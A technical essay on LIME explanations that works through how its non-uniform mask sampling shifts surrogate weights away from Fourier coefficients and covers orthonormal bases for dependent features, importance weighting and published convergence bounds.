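For example, a sentiment model might score the phrase "not without charm" as +1 (positive) if "not" and "without" are both present or both removed, and −1 if only one remains. As a function of the mask, this is f(z) = z₁z₂, a pure interaction.

Suppose each word independently stays with probability 3/4. This distribution arises in a version of LIME considered by Tan and colleagues, which draws masks uniformly and weights each by exp(−s/σ²), where s is the number of removed features. Every removal multiplies the weight by the same factor, so the features remain independent, and each stays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). That equals 3/4 when σ² = 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. As σ grows, the probability falls towards 1/2, which corresponds to uniform masks, and as σ shrinks, it rises towards 1.

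The surrogate has a constant and two slopes, and the only omitted term with a non-zero coefficient is z₁z₂. The two blocks of the Gram matrix are

G_CC = [1, 1/2, 1/2; 1/2, 1, 1/4; 1/2, 1/4, 1] and G_CR = [1/4; 1/2; 1/2],

with semicolons separating the rows. All three of the model's Fourier coefficients on C are zero, so the whole fit is omitted-variable bias. Solving the equations gives

g(z) = −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2.

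Under uniform masks the best linear fit is zero everywhere.

| Words kept | Probability under μ | Model f | Fit under μ | Fit under uniform masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 9/16 | +1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| only "not" | 3/16 | −1 | −1/4 | 0 |
| only "without" | 3/16 | −1 | −1/4 | 0 |
| neither | 1/16 | +1 | −5/4 | 0 |

The residual is (z₁ − 1/2)(z₂ − 1/2), and its average square under μ is (3/4)² = 9/16. The variance of f under μ is 15/16, so the fit accounts for 6/16 out of 15/16, an R² of 0.4. That is a mediocre score, but the uniform fit has an R² of zero on uniform masks.

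A simple formula covers any model when the features are independent with a common mean m. In that case the slope of feature i is its covariance with f divided by its variance. A parity χ_S that contains i contributes m^(|S|−1) times its Fourier coefficient, where |S| is the number of features in S, and a parity without i contributes nothing:

slope of feature i = Σ f̂(S) · m^(|S|−1), summed over the sets S that contain i.

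With m = 1/2, a feature's slope includes half the coefficient of every pair it belongs to, a quarter of the coefficient of every triple, and so on. The four-word parity in the previous section, 1/2 + z₁z₂z₃z₄/2, had weights of zero under uniform masks even though deleting any one of the words flipped the output. Here each of those words gets a slope of 1/16, which is small but has the right sign.

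### Is the weighted fit worse?

The bias is an error for someone who wants Fourier coefficients, but whether it is an error for a LIME user depends on what the user wants to know.

Someone reading "not without charm" probably wants to know how "not" and "without" each affect the output. Deleting either one changes it from +1 to −1. The uniform fit misses this effect because it gives both words a weight of zero. The weighted fit predicts a fall from 3/4 to −1/4, which is in the right direction but half the actual size. As the keep probability approaches 1, the slopes approach 1 and the prediction becomes exact.

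But the weighted fit does badly if the reader deletes both words. It predicts −5/4, while the model's output returns to +1. This case has a probability of only 1/16 under μ, so it gets little weight in the fit.

As long as the features are independent, a slope means the same thing as a Fourier coefficient, which is half the difference between the model's average outputs with and without the feature. The keep probability changes how many of the other features are present in those averages. About half of them are missing under uniform masks, but only a quarter are missing with p = 3/4. So in this case the extra term in the formula looks more like part of a different measurement than like contamination. That measurement is closer to what Ribeiro and colleagues wanted, since they aimed for fidelity near the input.

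One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples makes the difference visible. They work through several explanation methods by hand on a polynomial of three features:

f(z) = z₁/2 − z₂/3 + z₃/4 − z₁z₂/5 + z₁z₃/6 − z₂z₃/7.

In the paper's table, LIME's surrogate is z₁/2 − z₂/3 + z₃/4, the linear part of the Fourier expansion. It matches the model on none of the eight masks, and the paper marks it as wrong on all of them. But by the paper's own definition it is a truthful linear surrogate, and LIME produces it only if the effective distribution is uniform. The next table adds what LIME would return if the masks kept each feature with probability 3/4. The last column gives half the drop in the model's output when only that feature is removed from the intact input.

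| Feature | Slope under uniform masks | Slope with keep probability 3/4 | Half the fall when it alone is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.68 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The uniform fit ranks feature 1 as the most important, while the weighted fit ranks feature 2 first. Removing feature 2 from the intact input changes the output more than removing either of the other features. Each weighted slope is also closer than the corresponding uniform slope to the effect of removing that feature alone. This is one small polynomial, and another could give a different ordering, but it shows that departing from the Fourier coefficients can make an explanation more useful to someone interested in a particular input.

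Local weighting improves the linear fit but does not make it exact. For the model that outputs 1 only if all ten words of a text are present, the best linear fit under uniform masks predicted 0.01 for the intact text. The prediction rises to 0.24 with a keep probability of 3/4 and to 0.74 with 0.9. Buja and colleagues note that a linear model looks more nearly correct over a narrow range of inputs, and the same happens with masks as the keep probability rises. For z₁z₂, R² increases from 0.4 at a keep probability of 3/4 to 0.78 at 0.9.

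### What LIME's defaults do to an interaction

So far the features have been independent and most have been kept, which only loosely describes LIME's defaults. The table below gives the limiting slopes for the same pure interaction, f(z) = z₁z₂, under the default sampling and weights, with ten features that are all included in the surrogate. The slopes are calculated without the single intact sample that the software adds. For measuring the effect of removing one of the two interacting features from the intact input, the right slope would be 1.

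| Distribution | Slope of each interacting feature | Slope of each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform masks | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, keep probability 3/4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| LIME for text | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| LIME for images | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| LIME for tables | −0.47 | 0 |

In the text and image versions, the eight features that the model ignores receive small non-zero weights because the mask entries are not independent under these effective distributions. In the text version, the software first picks how many words to delete, so a sample that keeps one word is more likely to keep others. An interaction between two words then correlates slightly with the presence of every other word. Here the stray weights are about a twentieth the size of those for the features the model uses, but taking more samples does not remove them, and the interpretation of the weights in terms of average outputs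 is no longer exact.

The dependence also affects text explanations, where two words' mask entries have a correlation of about 0.07 under the default effective distribution. If LIME reports only six of the ten words, the slope of each reported word includes about 5% of the slope of each omitted word. This happens even if the model is linear, because feature selection leaves some of its terms out of the regression. If the masks kept each word independently, as uniform masks do, dropping a word would not change the remaining slopes.

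The tabular result is the most awkward for LIME because its slopes have the wrong sign. Even after weighting, a column stays in its original bin with a probability of only about 0.27, so m is −0.47 and the typical sample differs from the original in most columns. For the model z₁z₂, moving one of the two columns out of its bin raises the output if the other has already moved, as it usually has in these samples, but lowers it from +1 to −1 if the other is still in its bin. An explanation built on these samples would therefore show both columns as counting against the prediction, even though changing either one alone would overturn it.

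These effects can occur in an ordinary model with a strong interaction. In the tabular case, the default masks give the wrong sign because they produce samples too far from the input that LIME is supposed to explain. Uniform masks would have given zero, and masks that keep most columns would have given the right sign. Since those masks are also non-uniform, non-uniformity doesn't seem to be the problem in itself.

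LIME's image version comes closest to Zhang and colleagues' standard. Garreau and Mardaoui show that as the bandwidth grows, LIME's weight for a patch approaches twice the difference between the model's average output with that patch present and its average output overall. This limit is the patch's Fourier coefficient, doubled because the software uses 0/1 notation. With a very large bandwidth and enough samples, LIME for images therefore gives the same single-feature coefficients that the low-degree algorithm estimates.

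### Truthful to which distribution?

Zhang and colleagues define the truthful gap for a general inner product. The gap is zero exactly when the residual is orthogonal to every linear combination of the surrogate's terms. They fix the uniform distribution only when they turn to masks.

Orthogonality of the residual also defines a least-squares fit. So with unlimited samples, no penalty and a fixed set of terms, LIME's surrogate has a truthful gap of zero under LIME's effective distribution, for any model and any kernel that gives every mask some weight. This means that for each feature in the surrogate, the surrogate's predictions are right on average both over the masks that keep the feature and over those that remove it. In the example, the errors on the two masks that keep "not" are 1/4 and −3/4, with probabilities 9/16 and 3/16, so they cancel when weighted by probability.

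How large the gap is under some other distribution follows from Pythagoras' theorem. It equals the average squared difference between the surrogate and the best surrogate for that distribution. For the two fits to z₁z₂:

| Surrogate | Error, uniform masks | Gap, uniform masks | Error, keep probability 3/4 | Gap, keep probability 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2 | 25/16 | 9/16 | 9/16 | 0 |
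| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/16 |

Each surrogate is truthful under its own distribution but not under the other. The criticism that LIME is not truthful is correct for the first surrogate when truthfulness is measured with uniform masks, but the same criticism could be made of Harmonica when it is measured with local masks. It also applies to Zhang and colleagues' local variant of Harmonica, which they fit to masks that remove at most four features. On all three of their datasets, this variant was more accurate than ordinary Harmonica inside that region and less accurate far from it.

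*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) argues that this is unavoidable. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, all approximate the model over some neighbourhood and differ in the neighbourhood and the loss function. It then proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that if an explanation fits well over one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any simple function can achieve. The proof simply builds the second neighbourhood around an input that the explanation gets wrong. For z₁z₂, that smallest worst-case error is at least 1. If we add the errors on "both" and "neither" and subtract the errors on the two single-word masks, any linear surrogate cancels out and leaves 4, so at least one of the four errors is 1 or more, whatever the sampling distribution.

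Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood, which seems right. Uniform masks are also a choice of neighbourhood, and on a long text they delete about half the words. A fair complaint about LIME is that its defaults correspond to no neighbourhood that anyone would deliberately choose. The tabular slopes above support this complaint.

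### What is left of the objection

Because LIME's masks are not uniform, its weights are generally not the model's Fourier coefficients. They depend on the effective distribution and on which terms the surrogate leaves out, so a LIME weight has no fixed meaning until both are known. In the example, adding the product z₁z₂ to the surrogate changes both slopes from 1/2 to 0. Non-uniform masks do not imply that the surrogate is untruthful, unless "truthful" is defined as "truthful under uniform masks".

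The proofs for the low-degree algorithm and Harmonica do not carry over as they stand to LIME's masks, because they rely on parities being orthonormal, and under LIME's non-uniform sampling they are not. This removes only one route to a guarantee, and a different orthonormal basis might restore it.

LIME can use parity functions as ordinary regression terms, and Tan and colleagues explicitly allow such a surrogate in their generalised version of LIME. If the surrogate includes every term on which the model has a non-zero coefficient, then f̂_R in the bias formula is zero and the weighted fit recovers the Fourier coefficients exactly, whatever the weights. With pairs included, LIME would recover z₁z₂ exactly under any of the distributions above. Real models will still have some non-zero coefficients on higher-order terms that the surrogate omits, and the bias then depends on how large they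 are. The fit also needs more samples as the number of terms grows.

Whatever the mask distribution, leaving terms out means that different models can share an explanation. With a keep probability of 3/4, the model z₁z₂ and the linear model −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2 receive identical weights. Under uniform masks, z₁z₂ shares its explanation with a model that always outputs zero, which is arguably worse. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats this as a general limit. Its framework measures how much a user learns about the model from the explanation. Under this framework, common explanation methods are not informative with weak or no assumptions about the model, but they become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. The R² of the fit would distinguish the two models that share weights under the 3/4 masks, since it is 0.4 for z₁z₂ and 1 for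 the linear model, but LIME's web page does not show it.

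## Does non-uniform sampling rule out an orthonormal basis?

Non-uniform sampling does not rule out an orthonormal basis. The parity functions are orthonormal only under uniform masks, but every distribution that gives each mask a positive probability has an orthonormal basis. The objection by Zhang and colleagues makes more sense if it is about a readable basis, in which each function belongs to one set of features and depends only on those features, as each parity does. Some non-uniform distributions also have a readable basis, and these are exactly the non-uniform product distributions. So what matters is whether the features are sampled independently, which is true of some versions of LIME but not others.

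### A basis for any distribution

The Gram–Schmidt procedure builds an orthonormal basis from any list of functions in which none is a linear combination of the others. It goes through the list in order, subtracts from each function its projection onto the earlier ones, and rescales the remainder so that its average square is one. No parity is a linear combination of the others whenever every mask has a positive probability, so the procedure also yields 2^d orthonormal functions under LIME's effective distribution.

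An image with three patches is small enough to work through by hand. The image version of LIME draws all eight masks with equal probability. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the intact image has weight 1, a mask that removes one patch has weight 0.764, a mask that removes two has 0.240, and the mask that removes all three has 0.0003. Averaging over the masks with these weights gives

E[z_i] = 0.38 and E[z_i z_j] = −0.001.

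If the patches were independent, the second number would be 0.38² = 0.144. The correlation between two mask entries is about −0.17.

Starting from the constant and the three single features, Gram–Schmidt gives these functions, before rescaling:

- 1
- z₁ − 0.38
- z₂ − 0.38 + 0.17(z₁ − 0.38)
- z₃ − 0.38 + 0.20(z₁ − 0.38) + 0.20(z₂ − 0.38)

The third function involves two patches and the fourth involves all three, although LIME treats the patches alike. A different starting order would give different functions. The coefficient on the third function measures how the model's output varies with the part of z₂ that z₁ does not predict, which a user is unlikely to ask about.

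This matters less for a linear surrogate, because the weighted sums of the four functions are exactly the linear functions of the mask. We can therefore estimate each coefficient as a separate average, as in the low-degree algorithm, and then rewrite the sum as a constant plus one weight per patch, so the user never sees the basis. The result is truthful under LIME's effective distribution, apart from sampling error.

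The calculation needs the averages E[z_i] and E[z_i z_j], which are easy to get because LIME's distribution is known. Garreau and Mardaoui give an exact formula for the average weight of the masks that keep a given set of p patches:

α_p = (1/2^d) · Σ C(d − p, s) · w(s), summed over s from 0 to d,

where w(s) is the weight of a mask that removes s patches and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Then E[z_i] = 2α₁/α₀ − 1 and E[z_i z_j] = 1 − 4α₁/α₀ + 4α₂/α₀. All patches play the same role, so these two numbers determine the whole Gram matrix of a linear surrogate, whether the image has three patches or three hundred. It is hard to see this as a serious obstacle to using an orthonormal basis. But the weights that come out at the end still shift when a patch enters or leaves the surrogate, and only a readable basis would prevent that.

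### Independent features

Suppose each feature stays with the same probability, independently of the others, so that every mask entry has mean m. Centre and rescale each entry:

φ_i(z) = (z_i − m) / √(1 − m²).

For a set S of features, let φ_S be the product of the φ_i for i in S. These functions form an orthonormal basis, often called the biased Fourier basis. To check orthonormality, take two sets S and U. In the product of φ_S and φ_U, a feature in both sets contributes φ_i², which has mean 1, and a feature in only one contributes φ_i, which has mean 0. Because the features are independent, the mean of the product is the product of these means, which is 1 if S and U are the same and 0 otherwise.

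When m = 0, the φ_S are the ordinary parities. The construction also works if each feature has its own mean m_i. Learning theorists have used this basis for decades. Heidari and Khardon (2025) start from it in *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* and point out that it lacks some of the algebra of parities. The product of two parities is always another parity, whereas φ_i² is not constant. Parseval's identity, on which the guarantees mainly depend, still holds.

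The model z₁z₂ with keep probability 3/4, and so m = 1/2, shows what the new basis changes. Its expansion is

z₁z₂ = 1/4 + (√3/4)φ₁ + (√3/4)φ₂ + (3/4)φ₁φ₂.

The squared coefficients are 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16, which sum to 1, the average square of the model's output. Dropping the last term leaves −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2, the linear fit that weighted least squares gives. Its mean squared error is the square of the dropped coefficient, 9/16.

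Adding φ₁φ₂ to that linear surrogate changes none of the other coefficients, whereas adding z₁z₂ changed both slopes. Both extended surrogates equal the model on every mask, so they differ only in how they divide the output between single words and the pair. In the φ version, the term for a word still measures the word's average effect over masks that keep each of the other words with probability 3/4. LIME's weights are therefore unstable in this example because the added product is uncentred, and LIME could avoid this by centring each mask entry before multiplying.

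No distribution with dependent features has a readable orthonormal basis. Suppose a distribution has such a basis, and take two disjoint groups of features. For each group, the basis functions for its non-empty subsets span all the mean-zero functions of that group. Since the basis functions are orthogonal, every function of the first group is uncorrelated with every function of the second, so the two groups are independent. This holds for any two disjoint groups, so all the features are independent and the distribution is a product distribution.

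### What survives when features are dependent

With dependent features, a basis can be readable or orthonormal, but not both. Two recent constructions each keep one property and preserve as much of the other as possible.

Ferrere and colleagues keep the basis readable. Let p_S(z) be the probability that a random mask agrees with z on all the features in S. Their scaled parity function is

ψ_S(z) = χ_S(z) / (2^|S| · p_S(z)).

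Dividing by the probability gives rare patterns more weight, which compensates for the uneven sampling. Under uniform masks, p_S is 1/2^|S| everywhere and ψ_S is the ordinary parity. If every mask has positive probability, any model has exactly one expansion in these functions.

Each ψ_S is orthogonal to ψ_T for every smaller set T inside S. When ψ_Sψ_T is averaged over the masks, the probability p_S cancels the denominator of ψ_S, leaving a sum of χ_S(z)χ_T(z)/p_T(z) with one term for each pattern on S. The features in S but not in T affect only the signs of these terms, so the terms cancel in pairs, as they do for parities under uniform masks. If neither set contains the other, the inner product is generally not zero. For product distributions, Ferrere and colleagues prove that all the ψ_S are orthogonal to each other. In that case, the ψ_S equal the φ_S up to scale.

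This partial orthogonality limits how omitted terms affect a linear surrogate. If the surrogate leaves out the pair {1, 2}, the omitted term ψ is orthogonal to the constant and to the terms for features 1 and 2, so it can affect the fit only through its correlation with other features. Switching LIME to scaled parities would not change its linear explanations, though, because ψ_i is a linear function of z_i and the surrogate can still represent the same functions. The small weights that LIME gives to features the model ignores would remain until the surrogate included the interactions that cause them.

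Ferrere and colleagues tested their expansion on six datasets with yes/no features, using the distribution of the data instead of masks of one input. They kept only the terms for single features, or for single features and pairs, and fitted the coefficients by penalised regression. The fitted expansions reproduced 66% to 100% of the variation in the outputs of tree ensembles and neural networks, and took at most about two minutes on a laptop. These scores were computed largely on the same data used for fitting, so they somewhat overstate how well the expansions fit. They still suggest that a short expansion can describe real models under a distribution far from uniform, even without full orthogonality.

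Heidari and Khardon keep orthonormality instead. They want to learn logical formulas from examples, and they write the distribution as a Bayesian network, which orders the features and states how each depends on some of the earlier ones, its parents. Their basis function for a feature is its value minus its mean given its parents, divided by its standard deviation given its parents. The function for a set is again a product. To check that the functions for two sets are orthogonal, we average their product over the last feature in the order first. If only one of the sets contains that feature, this average is already zero.

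Any distribution has a Bayesian network, so this construction always works. However, a feature the model ignores can receive a non-zero coefficient. In the three-patch image, the second patch stays with probability 0.81 if the first is removed and 0.64 if the first stays. For a model that outputs z₂ and ignores the other patches, the coefficient on φ₁ is therefore −0.16, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the first patch lowers the prediction.

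Heidari and Khardon also show that an orthonormal basis does not by itself guarantee learning from few samples. The sample bound for Harmonica grows with the square of s, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They prove that s can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for a function of one feature, unless each feature has at most one parent and depends on it only weakly. LIME's dependent masks do not have that structure, because each entry depends on all the others.

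### Which versions of LIME have independent features

Independence is easy to check when a mask's probability depends only on the number of removals, as in the text and image versions. Under a product distribution, each further removal multiplies that probability by the same factor. An effective distribution has a readable basis only if it has this property.

The version of LIME with uniform masks and weights exp(−s/σ²) passes this test. These weights come from Euclidean distances, since a mask that removes s features is at squared distance s from the original in 0/1 notation. Tan and colleagues convert this version into GLIME-Binomial, which keeps each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and weights every sample equally. Apart from the rescaled ridge penalty, it converges to the same limit, with far fewer samples. So at least one version of LIME, with any bandwidth,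 has non-uniform masks and a readable orthonormal basis.

This version is not the default, however, and Tan and colleagues had to set the software's distance option to Euclidean in their experiments. A user who does the same should also change the bandwidth. With Euclidean distances, the default bandwidth of 0.25 implies a keep probability of 0.9997, which for an image of 100 patches puts 97% of the effective distribution on the intact image. To get a keep probability of 3/4, the user needs a bandwidth of about 0.67.

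The default cosine distance fails the test. In the three-patch image, the first removal multiplies the weight by 0.76, the second by 0.31 and the third by 0.001. Since each removal makes the next one less likely, the mask entries are negatively correlated.

The sampling in the 2016 paper, which makes every number of kept features equally likely, fails for a different reason. If that number can be anything from 0 to d, the procedure is equivalent to drawing a probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and then keeping each feature independently with that probability. Because the probability varies from mask to mask, seeing one feature kept makes it more likely that the others are kept too. Before weighting, the correlation between two entries is exactly 1/3 for any d. Exponential weights cannot remove this dependence, because they multiply a mask's probability by the same factor for each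 feature removed, while the sampling probabilities change by a factor that varies with each removal.

The table gives the figures for the software's defaults, without the single intact sample that the software adds.

| Version and size of input | Mean of a mask entry | Correlation between two entries | Readable orthonormal basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, 10 columns | −0.47 | 0 | yes |
| Image, 10 patches | 0.14 | −0.02 | no |
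| Image, 100 patches | 0.02 | −0.0003 | no, but the parities nearly are one |
| Text, 10 words | 0.35 | 0.07 | no |
| Text, 50 words | 0.40 | 0.18 | no |

Tabular LIME has a readable orthonormal basis by default, but it is also the version whose slopes can have the wrong sign when an interaction is strong, so an orthonormal basis is not evidence that the explanations are good. For images of ordinary size, the effective distribution is so close to uniform that the ordinary parities are nearly orthonormal, and the objection matters little in practice. The objection is strongest for text, where the correlation between words increases with the length of the text and levels off at about 0.2.

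### What a local basis costs

With a readable basis, the low-degree algorithm works as before, with masks drawn from the product distribution and φ_S in place of χ_S. But the basis functions can be larger in absolute value than parities, which are always +1 or −1. For m > 0, the function φ_i equals √((1 − m)/(1 + m)) when feature i is present and −√((1 + m)/(1 − m)) when it is missing. For a keep probability of 3/4, these values are about 0.58 and −1.73, and for 0.9 they are about 0.33 and −3. The absolute value of a product of k such functions can be as large as the k-th power of √((1 + m)/(1 − m)).

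The bound for uniform masks uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a number of samples that grows with the square of the averaged quantity's range. Under non-uniform sampling, each feature in a term therefore multiplies the required number of samples by (1 + m)/(1 − m), which is 3 at a keep probability of 3/4 and 9 at 0.9. Local sampling thus seems to need far more samples, especially for interactions.

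Most of this penalty comes from the inequality, though. Like parities, the φ_S have an average square of 1 under their own distribution. If a model's output is at most B in absolute value, the standard deviation of f(z)φ_S(z) is therefore at most B, whatever the keep probability. Bernstein's inequality uses the standard deviation as well as the range, and it gives much smaller query counts. For a text of 50 words and a classifier's probability shifted to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, the table shows how many queries both inequalities require to put every coefficient within 0.05 of the truth with probability 95%.

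| Terms in the surrogate | Uniform masks | Keep 3/4, Hoeffding | Keep 3/4, Bernstein | Keep 0.9, Hoeffding | Keep 0.9, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant and single words | 1,525 | 4,600 | 1,660 | 13,700 | 1,730 |
| also all pairs | 2,169 | 19,500 | 2,460 | 176,000 | 2,890 |
| also all triples | 2,728 | 73,600 | 3,290 | 1,990,000 | 5,270 |

Even for triples at a keep probability of 0.9, about 5,300 queries are enough, close to LIME's default of 5,000 for text.

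Converting the coefficients back into effects of removing words still magnifies their errors. The slope of z_i is the coefficient of φ_i divided by √(1 − m²), so an error of 0.05 in the coefficient becomes an error of 0.083 in the slope at a keep probability of 0.9. For a product of three centred entries, the same error grows to 0.23. Keeping the accuracy fixed in these units multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/(1 − m²) for each feature in the term. At a keep probability of 3/4, this multiplies the number by 1.3 for a single word and 2.4 for a triple. At 0.9, the factors are 2.8 and 21. More samples are needed because local masks rarely remove several given words at once. At 0.9, only one mask in a thousand removes all of three given words, so 5,000 masks include about five such cases. A user who wants a local explanation may not mind, since those cases matter little near the original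 text.

Harmonica can also use the biased basis, because Hazan and colleagues state their recovery lemma for any bounded orthonormal basis. The sample requirement depends on the square of the bound on the basis functions, so the factors of 3 and 9 per feature return, at least in the theorem. The sum of absolute coefficients, s, changes only a little for simple models. For a model that outputs 1 when k given words are all present and 0 otherwise, s is 1 under uniform masks and 1.18^k at a keep probability of 3/4.

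### Weighting the samples back to uniform

LIME could also keep the ordinary parities and correct for its sampling. If p(z) is the probability of drawing mask z, one gives each sample the weight

(1/2^d) / p(z)

in place of the proximity weight. This is importance weighting, a standard method for estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. The weighted average of f(z)χ_S(z) then has the Fourier coefficient as its expected value, whatever the sampling distribution, as long as it can produce every mask.

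The more uneven the weights are, the more samples are needed. The average squared weight, or second moment, is roughly the number of weighted samples needed to match one uniform sample. For d features, each kept independently with probability p, it is (1/(4p(1 − p)))^d. At p = 3/4 this equals (4/3)^d, which is about 100 for 16 features and 1.8 million for 50. With 16 features, 5,000 local masks would be about as informative as 50 uniform ones. With 50 features, they would be nearly useless, because local sampling almost never produces the masks that make up most of the uniform distribution.

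LIME's text sampling is much better suited to this, because it often produces masks that remove about half of the words. For a text of 50 words, the second moment is only about 4.0, so LIME's 5,000 masks are equivalent to about 1,250 uniform ones. The only mask this sampling cannot draw is the intact text, but the software adds it anyway, and it is just one of the 2^50 masks in the uniform average. For the image version, setting all the weights to 1 is enough.

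A uniform target distribution gives up locality, since the coefficients then describe the model on texts with about half their words missing. LIME's text masks can instead be weighted towards a product distribution, with each weight proportional to the mask's probability under that distribution divided by the probability of drawing it. For 50 words and a keep probability of 3/4, the weights' second moment is about 4.6, so the default sample is equivalent to nearly 1,100 direct draws from the product distribution. Changing only the weights would therefore give text LIME a local distribution with a readable orthonormal basis. This makes it hard to maintain that non-uniform sampling makes such a basis "difficult to incorporate", even if LIME's defaults lack one.

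### The critics' own local method

Harmonica-local, the local variant by Zhang and colleagues, meets the same obstacle, because it still fits parities. Take the smallest possible neighbourhood, the masks that remove at most one feature, and draw each with equal probability. There are d + 1 such masks and only one removes feature i, so

E[z_i] = (d − 1)/(d + 1).

For the 16 patches that the paper uses for ImageNet photographs, each mask entry has a mean of 0.88, while orthonormal parities would require a mean of 0. The entries are also not independent. A mask that removes one patch must keep all the others, so any two entries have a correlation of −1/16.

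In their experiments, the neighbourhood includes all masks with up to four removals. With 16 patches there are 2,517 such masks, of which 1,820 remove exactly four. If the method draws all the masks with equal probability, the mean of a mask entry is 0.54 and the correlation between two entries is −0.06. This distribution is further from uniform than that of LIME's image masks at a similar size, and neither has a readable orthonormal basis.

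A hard limit on the number of removals causes a further problem: most masks have probability zero, so the model's full expansion no longer has unique coefficients. With at most one removal, z₁z₂ equals z₁ + z₂ − 1 on every available mask, so no amount of data could separate an interaction between two features from their individual effects. With up to four removals, the same happens to products of five or more features, each of which equals some combination of smaller products on the available masks, although a surrogate with only singles, pairs and triples still has unique coefficients. Ferrere and colleagues regard this as an open problem for their own basis, because many decompositions of the model fit equally well and they know of no agreed rule for choosing one.

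Harmonica-local still works well in practice inside its neighbourhood, and so does Harmonica-anchor, a related method from the same paper. Harmonica-anchor picks several random masks as anchors, assigns every sample to the nearest anchor, and fits a separate surrogate to each group. None of the groups covers all masks, so the parities are not orthonormal in any of them. On ImageNet, for masks that remove at most one patch, its root-mean-square error with nine anchors was 0.043, compared with 0.129 for ordinary Harmonica with the same kinds of terms. Several surrogates have more freedom than one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the sampling, but it does show that a method can do well near the input without the orthonormal basis that critics find missing in LIME.

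Harmonica-local could sample a neighbourhood of similar size without these problems by keeping or removing each patch independently. With 16 patches and a keep probability of 3/4, a mask would remove four patches on average, compared with 3.7 when all masks with up to four removals are equally likely. Every mask would have a positive probability, so the expansion would be unique, and the φ_S would be orthonormal. GLIME-Binomial draws its masks this way.

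## What has been proved about LIME itself?

LIME used to lack theoretical guarantees, and Mardaoui and Garreau said so at the start of their 2021 analysis of text LIME. They then proved several theorems about it, and similar results now exist for images and tables.

A guarantee for LIME could mean that its weights converge as the number of masks grows, that the limit can be calculated, or that the limiting surrogate is close to the model. Convergence and formulas for the limit have been proved for all three versions of the software. Closeness has not been proved, and it cannot hold for every model, because any linear surrogate for z₁z₂ is wrong by at least 1 on some mask.

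### Convergence

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for a given model, image and bandwidth, the weights LIME computes from n random masks approach a fixed list of numbers. The model's output only has to be bounded. The weights are within ε of the limit (in Euclidean distance, over the whole list) with probability at least 1 − η once n exceeds a bound that grows as

d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε².

The proof relies on the fact that least squares without a penalty needs only two sets of averages over the masks. The first is a matrix of averaged weighted products of pairs of mask entries, and the second is a vector of averaged weighted products of each entry with the model's output. Hoeffding-type inequalities bound how far both are likely to be from their expected values. The fit multiplies the vector by the inverse of the matrix, so the proof must also bound how much this inverse can magnify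 errors.

At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is e⁶⁴, or about 6·10²⁷. With the constants included, an image of 100 patches needs about 10⁵¹ masks for an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence, while LIME draws 1,000.

LIME needs far fewer masks than the theorem requires. The proof uses the smallest possible weight for every mask, e^(−1/(2ν²)) or about 0.0003, which is the weight of the mask that removes everything. Raising the inverse of this number to the eighth power gives the e⁶⁴ in the bound. A typical mask has weight 0.50, for which the same calculation gives 256. By the usual large-sample formula for regression errors, a little over 10,000 masks should be enough to reach the accuracy of 0.1, even for a model with outputs between 0 and 1 that a linear function cannot fit at all. With the default 1,000 masks, the standard error of a single regression coefficient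 is at most about 0.03.

The theorems for text and tabular data have the same form. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For tabular data, c is the average factor that one column contributes to the proximity weight, and the figure assumes ten columns with four bins each.

| Version | Growth of the sufficient sample | Exponential factor at the default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Image | d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) / ε² | 6·10²⁷ |
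| Text | d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) / ε² | 3·10⁶⁹ |
| Tabular | d⁷ · e^(2/ν²) / (c^(4d) · ε²) | about 20 |

The tabular bandwidth grows with the number of columns, which keeps the exponential factor small, so Garreau and von Luxburg consider their theorem satisfactory for normal use. But its constants are so large that it still requires about 3·10²⁰ samples for ten columns and an accuracy of 0.1. All of these theorems are better read as proofs that a limit exists than as guides to how many samples to draw.

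The theorems also leave out the software's ridge penalty, which usually matters little, and its feature selection. Because they leave out feature selection, they do not cover an explanation that reports ten words from a text of fifty.

### Small weights and the ridge penalty

The penalty has a large effect when the proximity weights are tiny. Tan and colleagues analyse LIME with uniform masks and weights exp(−s/σ²), where s is the number of removed features. At σ = 0.25, a mask that removes 10 of 20 patches has weight e^(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Removing a single patch lowers the weight to about 10⁻⁷, and only about one mask in 50,000 removes fewer than two patches.

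A run with 1,000 masks will therefore probably contain no random mask with a weight above 10⁻¹⁴. The ridge penalty, however, adds the full square of every slope to the loss. Any slope large enough to fit the model's outputs would increase the penalty far more than it would reduce the error, so the fit leaves all the slopes near zero. The intact image has weight 1, but the constant term alone can match the model's output for it. Which patches rank highest then depends on the few masks that happened to remove the least, and Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to this.

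They prove that in this setting LIME converges with a sample of order

d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The proof in their appendix gives a smaller bound, with d⁵ · 2^(4d) · e^(4/σ²) in place of the first three factors. For GLIME-Binomial, which samples from the effective distribution directly, the bound is d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε², without any power of 2^d.

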